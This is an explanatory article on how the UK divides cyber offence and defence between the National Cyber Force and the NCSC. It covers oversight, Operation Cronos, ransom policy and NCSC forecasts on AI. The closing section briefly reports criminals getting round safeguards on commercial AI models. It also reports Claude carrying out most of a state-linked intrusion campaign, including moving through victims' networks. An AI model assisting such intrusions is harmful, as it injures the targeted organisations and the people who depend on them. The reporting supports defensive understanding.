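# The UK's National Cyber Force and National Cyber Security Centre: how offence and defence are divided

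## What the National Cyber Force and the National Cyber Security Centre each do

The United Kingdom divides cyber defence and cyber attack between two public bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), created in 2016, advises people and organisations in Britain on protecting their computer systems, helps manage serious attacks and assesses what attackers are likely to do next. The National Cyber Force (NCF), created in 2020, interferes with the systems that hostile states, terrorists and criminals rely on. Both have roots in GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and still depend on it.

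GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications and other electronic signals. It is a civilian department whose leaders answer to the Foreign Secretary, although it has always worked closely with the armed forces. Its offensive work predates both the NCF and the NCSC. In the closing chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), Conrad Prince, a former senior UK intelligence official, points out that the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which put GCHQ on a statutory footing, already allowed it to interfere with electromagnetic emissions. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the essay collection. The NCF paid for it and a serving NCF official wrote one of the chapters, so it is not fully independent, though several contributors openly criticise the force's thinking.

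### The NCSC

The government set up the NCSC under a five-year, £1.9 billion cyber security strategy. The aim, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2018* (2018), was to bring the country's best intelligence and expertise into a single centre. In its *Annual Review 2020* (2020), the NCSC calls itself the UK's "technical authority for cyber threats", which in practice means that it holds the government's engineering knowledge.

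Much of the NCSC's work is giving advice. It publishes guidance for households, schools, small firms, large companies and the public sector, along with analyses of malicious software and warnings about current attacks. It also runs Active Cyber Defence, a programme with industry that by 2018 was blocking millions of attacks a month. When an attack succeeds, NCSC responders work with law enforcement on the most serious cases, while smaller victims can follow published instructions for recovering a hacked account or an infected machine. The NCSC also assesses the threat, and some of its assessments are public forecasts that use set phrases to express levels of probability.

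The NCSC does almost all of this work in the open. It names its chief executive, Richard Horne, who launched its latest annual review with a public speech in November 2026. The review (NCSC, 2026) covers the organisation's tenth year, from September 2025 to August 2026.

### The NCF

The NCF carries out cyber effects operations, which the government's 2022 cyber strategy defines as adding, deleting or manipulating data on a system or network to produce a physical, virtual or cognitive effect. Cognitive effects are changes in what an adversary believes and trusts, and the NCF has built a doctrine around such effects.

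The force had predecessors. A government strategy of 2011 mentioned a Joint Cyber Unit that GCHQ hosted at Cheltenham, and GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence reportedly began a National Offensive Cyber Programme in 2014. The NCF took over from that programme in 2020 and put the people under one command. The fullest official account of the result is the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). Four organisations contribute:

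- GCHQ brings global intelligence.
- The Ministry of Defence brings military planning and operational experience.
- The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory brings scientific and technical skills.
- The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) brings its experience of recruiting and running agents and of delivering clandestine technology.

Once planned growth is complete, the NCF expects about half its staff to come from defence and half from the intelligence agencies. Neil Ashdown, a researcher on offensive cyber who contributed to work by MacColl and colleagues, calls this hybrid "the ultimate fudge", a compromise that leaves the force without even its own email domain. He means this partly as praise, because a small national security establishment can make such compromises through personal trust.

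The force's first two commanders came from different sides of the partnership. James Babbage, the first, had spent nearly 30 years at GCHQ. Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, from the armed forces, succeeded him in October 2023. GCHQ confirmed that a third commander took over in September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*). Officials had still not released the new commander's name when King Charles III opened the force's permanent headquarters on 16 November 2026. Staff had already moved into the building, Ribble House, near the village of Samlesbury in Lancashire. The government has committed £5 billion to the NCF through 2030, according to *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026). The 2021 announcement of the site projected thousands of jobs for the region, but the official release about the opening gave neither a current jobs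 figure nor a construction cost (EconoTimes, 2026, *King Charles III Opens National Cyber Force Headquarters in Lancashire*).

The two bodies compare as follows.

| | NCSC | NCF |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect systems in the UK and limit the harm from attacks | Disrupt, influence or expose adversaries through the technology they use |
| Place in government | Part of GCHQ | Partnership of defence and the intelligence agencies |
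| Powers | Advice, technical services and help with incidents | Covert interference with adversaries' systems, under warrants and authorisations |
| Ministers | Foreign Secretary, through GCHQ | Foreign Secretary and Defence Secretary jointly |
| Openness | Publishes as a matter of course | As a rule, does not acknowledge operations |
| Typical output | Guidance, warnings, threat assessments, an annual review | A covert operation, often one step in a longer campaign |

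The NCF sorts its operations into three categories. One counters terrorists, criminals and states that use the internet to do harm across borders, for example by spreading extremist media or images of child sexual abuse. Another counters threats to cyber security itself, meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. These are called counter-cyber operations. They target the people who carry out cyber attacks, and they are where the NCF's work overlaps most directly with the NCSC's. The NCF reports acting "in support of NCSC" against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and stealthy hacking groups, usually backed by a state. The third category supports military operations and foreign policy, for example by protecting deployed troops or disrupting sanctions evasion.

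How the force divides its effort among the three is secret, as is nearly everything about individual operations. The NCF argues that acknowledging operations would help adversaries build better defences and would remove a useful uncertainty, because a target who cannot tell an attack from a malfunction may stop trusting the equipment. MacColl and colleagues' editors say that researchers have almost no primary evidence. The public information is mostly the NCF's description of its own methods, with examples that omit the target, date and result.

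### How the NCF authorises an operation

NCF operations start from priorities set by the National Security Council, the committee in which senior ministers settle security policy. Officials from several departments turn these priorities into requirements, which ministers endorse. The NCF says it would "rarely if ever get involved" where police action, sanctions, diplomacy or another established tool can deal with a problem.

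If a cyber operation looks useful, planners define its objectives, its risks and what would count as success. They study the target's systems, refine the technical tools and write a plan. The plan then has to pass several stages of approval, where officials weigh its feasibility, likely benefit and risk. The NCF says it learns from all proposals, "not just those that are approved and delivered", which implies that some do not go ahead. After an operation, the force reviews its effect, which it admits is often very hard to measure. It is much easier to show that a server stopped working than to show that its owner gave up a plan.

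Lawyers advise on both domestic and international law before anyone approves an operation. Every operation must fall within GCHQ's functions under the 1994 Act, which are national security, economic wellbeing where national security is at stake, and the prevention or detection of serious crime. This has an odd result. A military officer serving in the NCF works, for these purposes, within the statutory limits of a civilian intelligence agency. Depending on what an operation involves, it also needs warrants or authorisations under one or more of three laws:

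- the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the source of GCHQ's basic powers;
- the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which deals with covert surveillance and the use of informants;
- the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which deals with intercepting communications and hacking into equipment.

The law of war also applies in an armed conflict. The NCF says responsibility for each sign-off is clear at every point, but it has not published the chain of approval, so outsiders cannot tell which operations go to a minister individually and which go ahead under a broader permission.

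The Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary, who in November 2026 were Ed Miliband and Wes Streeting, are jointly accountable for what the NCF does. Three institutions outside the chain of command also scrutinise it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews its use of various statutory powers, and the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees it from Parliament. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court, hears complaints, although targets who mistake an operation for a technical fault are unlikely to make one.

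The National Cyber Force counts this regime among the strongest in the world, and it may be right. The legal structure is public, and the UK has disclosed more about it than many states have about theirs. But ministers, the commissioner and the committee hold the evidence of how well it works, so the public has to take a good deal on trust.

### Accountable, precise and calibrated

The NCF applies three principles of its own in addition to the law, and Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, gives their definitions. An operation is accountable if it complies with domestic and international law and with national values. It is precise if planners time and target it using a deep understanding of the systems involved. It is calibrated if they have carefully assessed its impact, including the chance of escalating a dispute, and keep adjusting that assessment as events develop.

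These principles also have a diplomatic purpose. When the NCF published them, the UK government contrasted them with the "reckless and indiscriminate" activity of its adversaries. But principles this general exclude very little. Martin observes that the force gave little detail on how it applies ethical standards to operations. Without an example, outsiders cannot tell what planners would reject as imprecise.

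Contributors to MacColl and colleagues' paper disagree about how the principles affect British operations. An NCF official writing as "DW" thinks the principles could needlessly constrain those operations by the 2030s unless they change. Charl van der Walt and colleagues argue that restraint instead forces a country with limited resources to reflect and to choose its targets well. Prince concedes that states with few scruples have more options, but he regards the commitment to the principles as essential because a democracy that wants public permission to run such operations has to show how it differs from Russia or China. Prince and DW could both be right, since he is concerned with legitimacy and DW with effectiveness.

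### The contrast with US Cyber Command

The NCF exists only to deliver cyber effects and has no remit to defend networks. US Cyber Command, the American military's organisation for cyber operations, has both an offensive and a cyber security remit. Prince treats the NCF's exclusive focus on effects as a distinguishing feature of the British approach. The parent agencies also differ. GCHQ's closest American counterpart, the National Security Agency, belongs to the Department of Defense and always has a serving military officer as its head. Prince attributes the wide range of the NCF's work, which covers crime and terrorism as well as war, to GCHQ's civilian culture and broad remit.

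He adds that the British approach "does not particularly emphasise counter-cyber operations". This is slightly at odds with the NCF's own list, in which countering threats to cyber security is one of three categories. The two statements are compatible if a remit means responsibility for keeping systems safe. The NCF may make British networks safer by attacking a hacking group, but it does not secure those networks, advise their owners or answer for breaches. That does not settle how much counter-cyber work the NCF does, and Prince's remark on this is an informed judgement without published figures to support it.

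Despite this contrast, British and American practitioners both reject the comparison between cyber tools and nuclear weapons, and believe in using their capabilities regularly instead of holding them in reserve. As Babbage put it in 2023, "Red buttons become rusty buttons". According to Ashdown, the larger difference is that American law separates military from intelligence activity more formally, while the British system mixes people and powers from both.

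Having separate organisations does not remove the tension between attack and defence. When GCHQ finds a software flaw, for instance, it has to decide whether to disclose it or keep it for intelligence use, through what it calls the equities process. *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (2021), by Joe Devanny and colleagues, concludes that the security of domestic cyberspace should continue to come first. Ciaran Martin, the founder of the NCSC, endorsed that conclusion in his foreword.

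### Other bodies that may act

The National Crime Agency (NCA), the police body that leads British action against serious cybercrime, also runs disruptive operations. The NCA, not the NCF, led Operation Cronos against the ransomware group LockBit.

The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed the newer Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, under the name CyberEM Command, to coordinate cyber operations and electronic warfare (the jamming and deception of signals) across the armed forces. The force gives defence a single authority for this work and, according to The Strategist's *Britain brings together cyber and EW. Australia, take note*, a main military point of contact. The NCF still carries out the offensive operations.

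The new force, however, complicates the account of priorities that the NCF gave in 2023. Carolyn Swinney, a serving Royal Air Force officer, writes in MacColl and colleagues that the command now sets the NCF's operational priorities on behalf of the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Taken literally, that would put all of the NCF's work under military direction. Swinney later describes the command's role more narrowly, as setting priorities across defence while the NCF remains accountable to both ministries. The narrower reading fits better with a force that also works on terrorism and child abuse, but no public document explains what happens when a military request and a criminal investigation compete for the same specialists.

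The NCF's roles may well compete. Prince describes it as a covert action agency, a component of the armed forces and a protector of the country against threats that include cyber attack. Andrew Dwyer, an academic who shares the closing chapter with him, finds it hard to imagine the force sustaining operations in a war while also pursuing cybercriminals. Prince doubts that it can be the only part of government conducting cyber effects operations, and would prefer it to act as a centre of expertise that helps others, including the NCA, run their own.

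## Responding to ransomware groups and hostile states

The NCSC or the police are usually the first to deal with a serious cyber attack on a British organisation. The NCF gets involved late, if at all, and the public seldom learns whether it did. Attacks by criminals and by hostile states are handled the same way at first, since victims rarely know who has broken into their systems. Many criminal attacks involve ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attackers can demand payment.

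### From the first report to the response

The NCSC and law enforcement sort incidents into six categories by severity, and the category largely determines who leads the response. Officials call incidents in the top three categories "nationally significant". Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* describes the arrangements for the lower three.

| Category | Severity | Who leads |
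|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating |
| 2 | Highly significant | NCSC, working with the NCA |
| 3 | Significant | NCSC, working with law enforcement |
| 4 | Substantial | NCSC or law enforcement, depending on the case |
| 5 | Moderate | Law enforcement |
| 6 | Localised | Local police |

The NCSC's responders give the victim technical advice and what they know about the attacker. A commercial firm normally rebuilds the systems at the victim's expense, and the NCA or a regional police unit gathers evidence. These jobs can conflict, because a manufacturer wants its production lines running again while an investigator wants the compromised servers left alone. Delay is expensive. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover put the direct costs of the 2025 attack on it at about £196 million. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks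 the attack helped to hold national growth to 0.1% in the third quarter of that year.

Meanwhile NCSC analysts try to work out who was responsible, a process called technical attribution. They compare the malicious software, the servers and the attackers' habits with earlier cases and with secret intelligence, and say how confident they are in the result. Ministers make the separate, political decision about whether to name the culprit in public. They may have reasons to keep quiet, because an accusation can reveal how the intelligence agencies know who was responsible and prompt questions about what the government will do next.

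Different bodies control the options that follow:

- The NCSC can warn other likely victims. After researchers found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a great many websites use, it issued 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations, according to Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.
- The Foreign Office can impose sanctions, which also make it illegal to pay a ransom to the person named.
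- The NCA and other police forces can arrest suspects who are within reach.
- The NCA or the NCF can disrupt the attackers' own systems.

Many ransomware operators live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, so disruption is often the only response that affects them directly. The National Cyber Force (NCF) lists the ability to reach adversaries "irrespective of geography" as an advantage of cyber operations. Outsiders cannot tell who makes the decision if the National Crime Agency wants to keep watching a group that the NCF could disrupt.

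### How many attacks there are

Between September 2025 and August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks. It judged that 337 needed its support and rated 80 as nationally significant. The year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it received 1,727 reports, supported 429 cases and rated 204 as nationally significant. Of those 204, 18 were in the second-highest category and none were in the highest.

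The count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 and then fell to 80 in three years. The fall contrasts with Horne's warning in November 2026 of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Serious attacks may have become rarer for a time, or the NCSC may have graded them differently, but the totals don't show which. They also exclude attacks that victims did not disclose.

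In a June 2026 lecture hosted by RUSI, Horne gave a separate figure for critical national infrastructure (CNI), the systems such as power, water, hospitals and finance that the country depends on. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its supporting businesses in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) places the same incidents between January and May and attributes all of them to states. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* agrees with RUSI on both the period and the share linked to states, so RUSI's figures are probably right.

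The rate is still high. The lecture's year and the annual review's year overlap by nine months. If the NCSC defines an incident the same way in both, probably more than half of the cases it supported involved critical national infrastructure, and most of those fell short of national significance. State intrusions would often fall short of it, because a spy who spends a year reading a water company's network diagrams doesn't interrupt the water supply. The danger is what that access would allow later.

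### The doctrine of cognitive effect

The NCF calls its approach to disruption the doctrine of cognitive effect. It aims to change how adversaries behave by exploiting their dependence on digital technology. Some operations stop an action, such as a terrorist group's release of a propaganda video, at an important moment. Others affect the adversary's judgement by degrading the information people receive, hampering their communications or making them doubt their own equipment.

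A criminal group that loses a server can rent another, so the National Cyber Force finds that it can often achieve more by making systems work badly over a period than by knocking them out. If messages between two gang members keep going astray, the members may blame the software or each other, and they lose time either way. Their loss of confidence can persist after the technical fault ends, even if the fault lasts only days. But if the force strikes the same target repeatedly, the target may only learn to protect itself.

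Monica Kello and Richard Harknett, in a chapter for MacColl and colleagues, write that such campaigns impose technical, organisational and psychological "friction". They argue that linked operations wear down trust within a group in a way that isolated ones do not, and cite Operation Cronos as evidence. Cronos was a police operation, but it is the fullest public test of the NCF's doctrine because so little has been published about the NCF's own work.

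### Operation Cronos

LockBit appeared at the end of 2019 and sold ransomware as a service. According to eucrim's *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted*, a core team wrote the software, ran the website and licensed the code to "affiliates", hackers who broke into victims' networks. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* attributes 25% of ransomware attacks in 2023–2024 to LockBit, along with thousands of victims and billions in losses from ransoms and recovery costs.

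The NCA, not the NCF, led the international operation against the group. The Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world's most harmful ransomware criminals* calls the investigation "Europol-led", but Europol's role was to coordinate the national forces. It is not publicly known whether the NCF or GCHQ helped.

Investigators got inside LockBit's systems and took control of them in February 2024. The published results were substantial:

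- Police took over 34 servers in eight countries.
- They closed 14,000 rogue accounts and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.
- French gendarmes arrested two suspects, in Poland and Ukraine, and French and American authorities issued three more arrest warrants and five indictments.
- Officers developed decryption tools for victims, and the NCA said it had obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys.

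The police also tried to damage the group's reputation. They took over the portal that affiliates used and left a message there saying that they now had the affiliates' chats and details of their victims and the sums they had stolen. NetSec.news' *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released* reproduces the message, which also said, "You can thank LockBitSupp and their flawed infrastructure for this situation". LockBitSupp was the alias of the group's administrator. The NCA also announced that the servers still held data from victims who had paid, which made LockBit's promises to delete stolen files look worthless.

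In May 2024 the NCA said it had identified 194 affiliates, most of them known publicly only by their usernames. It named LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, and Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him. Global Relay's *LockBit are locked out* quotes Graeme Biggar, then the head of the NCA, as saying in February that the operation had damaged the capability "and most notably, the credibility" of LockBit.

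Cronos fits the theory of cognitive effect well, but it depended on publicity instead of the NCF's usual ambiguity. Affiliates would lose trust in LockBit only if they knew that the police had been inside its systems, and a force that keeps its operations secret would have found it hard to tell them.

LockBit put up a new website within a week of Operation Cronos. The NCA reported in May 2024 that the group's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since the operation, that only 69 affiliates remained active, and that LockBit was padding its new site with old victims. The NCA was assessing its own operation, but later events broadly support its account. In May 2025 an unknown intruder broke into LockBit's affiliate panel and leaked its database. Cronos crippled LockBit for roughly a year and a half, but in September 2025 the group released version 5.0 of its software, and the security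 company Check Point counted about a dozen new victims that month.

The effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to see. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by about 35% in 2024 and attributed part of the fall to police action. But affiliates can take their skills to another group, and the NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025. Crippling the largest ransomware group therefore did not lead to a lasting reduction in the NCSC's workload, although the count includes state attacks and so does not prove that Cronos failed.

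### Proposals to restrict ransom payments

Cutting off ransomware groups' money might work where the effects of disrupting their operations are temporary. In *A Hostage to Fortune* (2023), Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy warned of a high risk of a catastrophic ransomware attack. It criticised the Home Office for giving ransomware too little attention and wanted the Cabinet Office to take over responsibility. The government refused in its March 2024 reply, and the committee's chair, Margaret Beckett, accused it of an "ostrich strategy".

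In January 2025, the Home Office proposed banning ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other victims would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could advise them and stop payments that might break sanctions. Victims would also have to report attacks, with a first report due within 72 hours. After a consultation, the department said in July 2025 that it would take the proposals forward.

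Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding head, had called for a ban on ransom payments in 2024, on the reasoning that criminals attack hospitals because hospitals might pay. But under a ban, a hospital that could not restore its records would have no lawful way to buy them back. A partial ban may also push criminals towards the private companies it does not cover. Compulsory reporting carries less risk and would be useful whether or not a ban is right, because the NCSC's figures currently depend on what victims choose to disclose.

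### Acting against state hackers

Rules on ransom payments do nothing to stop a state that wants secrets or sabotage. The National Cyber Force says it acts "in support of NCSC" against advanced persistent threats, using behavioural science to undermine the working methods of particular groups. It says this has allowed it to constrain a group for longer than in earlier operations. It does not name the group or give a date or duration, and the claim implies that earlier effects wore off fairly soon. "In support of" is also vague, since it could mean that the NCSC requests such operations, contributes its knowledge of the group or only benefits when the attacks slow down.

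Ministers disclose more when they publicly accuse a state. Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. Such an accusation alerts grid operators elsewhere and gives allies grounds for sanctions, but it will not bring an FSB officer before a British court. It is not publicly known whether the NCF has taken any action against Centre 16.

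### When GCHQ finds a flaw

Attack and defence meet most directly in the equities process, by which GCHQ decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. GCHQ published an account of the process in November 2018. The starting position is that disclosure serves the national interest, and anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret has to justify doing so.

Technical experts from across the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, consider the flaw first. If they cannot agree, it goes to an Equity Board, which an NCSC official usually chairs. The NCSC's chief executive heads the committee that oversees the process and can refer exceptional cases to the director of GCHQ and, if necessary, the Foreign Secretary. At each stage officials weigh whether anyone can fix or mitigate the flaw, how much intelligence it would yield, and how much harm could follow for the government, critical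 national infrastructure, companies and the public if someone else found it. They review any decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

This gives the defenders strong influence in principle. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so GCHQ is judging between its own two purposes, and it does not publish how many flaws it keeps secret. The process also excludes some flaws, including those in products the manufacturer no longer supports and those a foreign partner has already assessed and shared. The published account predates the NCF, so it does not cover how the force's needs are weighed, although a flaw that is useful for spying may be just as useful for disruption.

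The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost, and it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Critics of secretly stockpiling software flaws have cited it ever since. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but the affected organisations had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time to install it, but they might still not have done so.

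### Disputes over priorities and cost

The argument for making counter-cyber operations the NCF's first priority is based on the damage attackers do. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research reported by Constantin. But the force also has a much wider remit, which it concedes requires "a high degree of prioritisation". If Prince is right that the British approach gives counter-cyber work no particular emphasis, other work has probably often taken priority, as Dwyer's doubts about wartime also suggest.

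For ransomware, Operation Cronos supports Prince's idea that the NCF should lend its expertise to agencies such as the NCA. The police could make arrests, bring charges and address the affiliates openly, and the publicity caused much of the damage to the group. The case for the NCF taking the lead is stronger against state hackers, because the NCA cannot arrest a unit of Russian intelligence officers in Moscow and sanctions are unlikely to trouble them much. This division would also fit the NCF's own rule of staying out where traditional responses work best.

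It is harder to judge whether offence is worth the resources it uses, compared with defence. In *Cyber Weapons Are Called Viruses for a Reason*, a lecture at King's College London in November 2020, Ciaran Martin argued that a country as dependent on the internet as Britain gains more from making it secure than from finding new ways to attack through it. He also warned against exaggerating what offensive operations can do.

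The NCSC's recent findings support him. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that even state-backed hackers often relied on flaws for which a patch already existed. Applying a patch stops anyone from exploiting that flaw, whereas an NCF operation hinders one group for a while.

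The NCF treats resilience as central to the country's defence and accepts that there is limited evidence that cyber operations are a main contributor to deterrence. It also admits that even when an adversary changes course, it can be difficult to attribute the change to a particular operation. The force is working with assessment teams elsewhere in government on better measures of effect, partly to show a return on its funding. Until it publishes such measures, outsiders cannot judge whether the £5 billion committed to it would have bought more security if the government had spent it on cyber defence.

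The effect of defence is also hard to measure, since nobody can count the attacks that a patch prevented. Defence depends on thousands of organisations following the NCSC's advice, and Horne complains that many still neglect the basics. Disrupting attackers can at least give these organisations more time, and it gave LockBit's potential victims about eighteen months.

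## How to read the NCSC's assessments of AI and the cyber threat

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI affects the cyber threat, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Each makes forecasts for a set period, using fixed phrases for probability that press reports often misstate. Enough time has passed to check much of the first assessment and part of the second.

### How analysts make an assessment

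A team called NCSC Assessment writes the reports. It combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and open sources, and consults experts in government, companies and allied countries. It follows the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets common methods for analysts across government, including the probability yardstick, which ties phrases to ranges of probability.

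| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some phrases indicate a higher probability than they would in conversation. A "realistic possibility" is nearly an even chance, and an "unlikely" event should happen about three times in ten. There are also gaps between the phrases' probability ranges, so an analyst who puts a chance at 78% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely".

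Suppose analysts make ten independent judgements and rate each one "highly likely". If the ratings are accurate, about eight or nine should come true. At 85% each, all ten would come true about one time in five, so a reader can infer very little about the analysts from a single failure. Four or more failures would happen about one time in twenty, and would be a good reason to doubt the analysts.

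Nearly all of the NCSC's judgements about AI depend on how fast AI models improve, so analysts who misjudge that will get several forecasts wrong in the same direction. The 2024 assessment made this dependence explicit by assuming "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" over the two years it covered and recommending that readers keep the assumption under review.

Outsiders also cannot see how much evidence supports each phrase. British intelligence analysts distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the evidence, but the first two AI assessments give only the probability. They do not show which judgements rest on secret intelligence and which on published research. A judgement is therefore a record of what well-informed people believed on a certain date. It is not separate evidence that they were right, even when a minister or a security company repeats it.

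### The three assessments compared

The NCSC's first assessment was *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed sixteen months later. The latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in the same month as the NCSC's 2026 annual review, which includes a chapter on AI called *The impact of AI on cyber threat*. The judgements in the last column come from the annual review.

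| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Two years | To 2027 | To 2028 |
| Main judgement | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | AI will almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective, and threats more frequent and intense | AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations |
| Where AI helps most | Deceiving people, especially by phishing | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Scaling up existing methods |
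| Who gains | Novices improve most at phishing; capable states are best placed for advanced uses | Capable states, and criminals who get round the safeguards on commercial models | Criminals and states, with China best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure |

The largest change came between the first two assessments. In 2024 the analysts expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception, such as writing phishing emails without the spelling mistakes that give them away. By 2025 they thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The 2025 assessment also treated the AI systems that companies were installing as targets, which the first had not.

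In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected defenders to benefit unevenly. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and thought there would almost certainly be a divide between well-protected systems and a large number of weaker ones.

### What the 2024 assessment got right and wrong

The two years covered by the first assessment ended in January 2026, so it is now a historical document. It estimated the "uplift", or gain in capability, that AI would give attackers at different levels of skill.

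| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
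| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale is easy to misread because plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". Uplift also measures how much attackers improve from their starting point, not how dangerous they are or how many attacks will happen. A beginner whose phishing emails go from unconvincing to passable has gained more than a Russian intelligence unit that was already good at them, but the unit remains much more dangerous. A criminal gang might use its new abilities to choose richer victims without attacking more often.

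The estimates for malware and exploits seem inconsistent with the text. The table gives novices a moderate gain, but the analysts wrote that any limited uplift in this area was highly likely to go to attackers who were already capable. The most likely explanation is that they expected novices to buy tools from skilled criminals, a trade they thought almost certain to develop.

The NCSC reasoned that AI can help ransomware criminals without writing the ransomware. Criminals need access to a network before they can lock or steal anything, and they often get it through phishing, which can deliver malicious software or capture a password. AI makes phishing more convincing and helps criminals research their targets. Once inside, they can use AI to summarise files quickly and find the most valuable ones. The NCSC thought it almost certain that criminals would go on using AI in these ways, but only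 "likely" that their use of it to gain access would add to the global ransomware threat.

Several of these judgements held up. The analysts thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and the best-known cases date from that year. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding tool in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and had broken into a small number of them.

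The second case also shows where the forecast fell short. Claude helped the intruders move through victims' networks, where the NCSC had expected AI to give minimal uplift at most. The NCSC had also stressed that attackers would need good training data of their own, but this group used a commercial product. The NCSC had seen a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less over time, and that happened within the two years the forecast covered.

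Nobody can reliably check the NCSC's main judgement, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its published incident totals do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and attackers rarely leave proof of whether they used it. AI developers' misuse reports help only a little, because each company chooses which cases to publish and can see misuse of its own service but not of models that criminals have downloaded.

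### Faster exploitation of known flaws

When a software company issues a fix, attackers learn of the flaw and can look for organisations that have not yet installed the fix. In January 2024 the NCSC said the time between a fix and the first attacks was already falling, and thought AI highly likely to make the problem worse by speeding up the search for vulnerable machines. By May 2025 it reported that the gap had shrunk to days and thought AI almost certain to reduce it further.

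In June 2026 Horne applied the forecast to critical national infrastructure. He expected attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" by 2028, which Computer Weekly reports as "likely". The annual review added that AI could help attackers exploit flaws before organisations apply the patches, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*.

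So far, there is stronger evidence that AI helps people find flaws than that it helps them exploit those flaws. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. Yet Martin reports that experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation by November 2026. In October, PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for two flaws found with the help of AI, and attackers broke into a researcher's decoy servers within five days. SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), found no reports of large-scale attacks.

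That episode fits the NCSC's description of a gap measured in days. It does not establish that AI shortened the gap, because even before these models existed, attackers were exploiting flaws within days. The prediction that AI would lead to more attacks on unpatched systems remains plausible but unconfirmed.

### How far an attack can run without people

In 2024 the NCSC expected malware development, vulnerability research and movement through networks to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. In 2025 it forecast more specifically that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would need to remain involved.

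The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported six months later was only just consistent with this. The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. Some of the passwords Claude supposedly obtained did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

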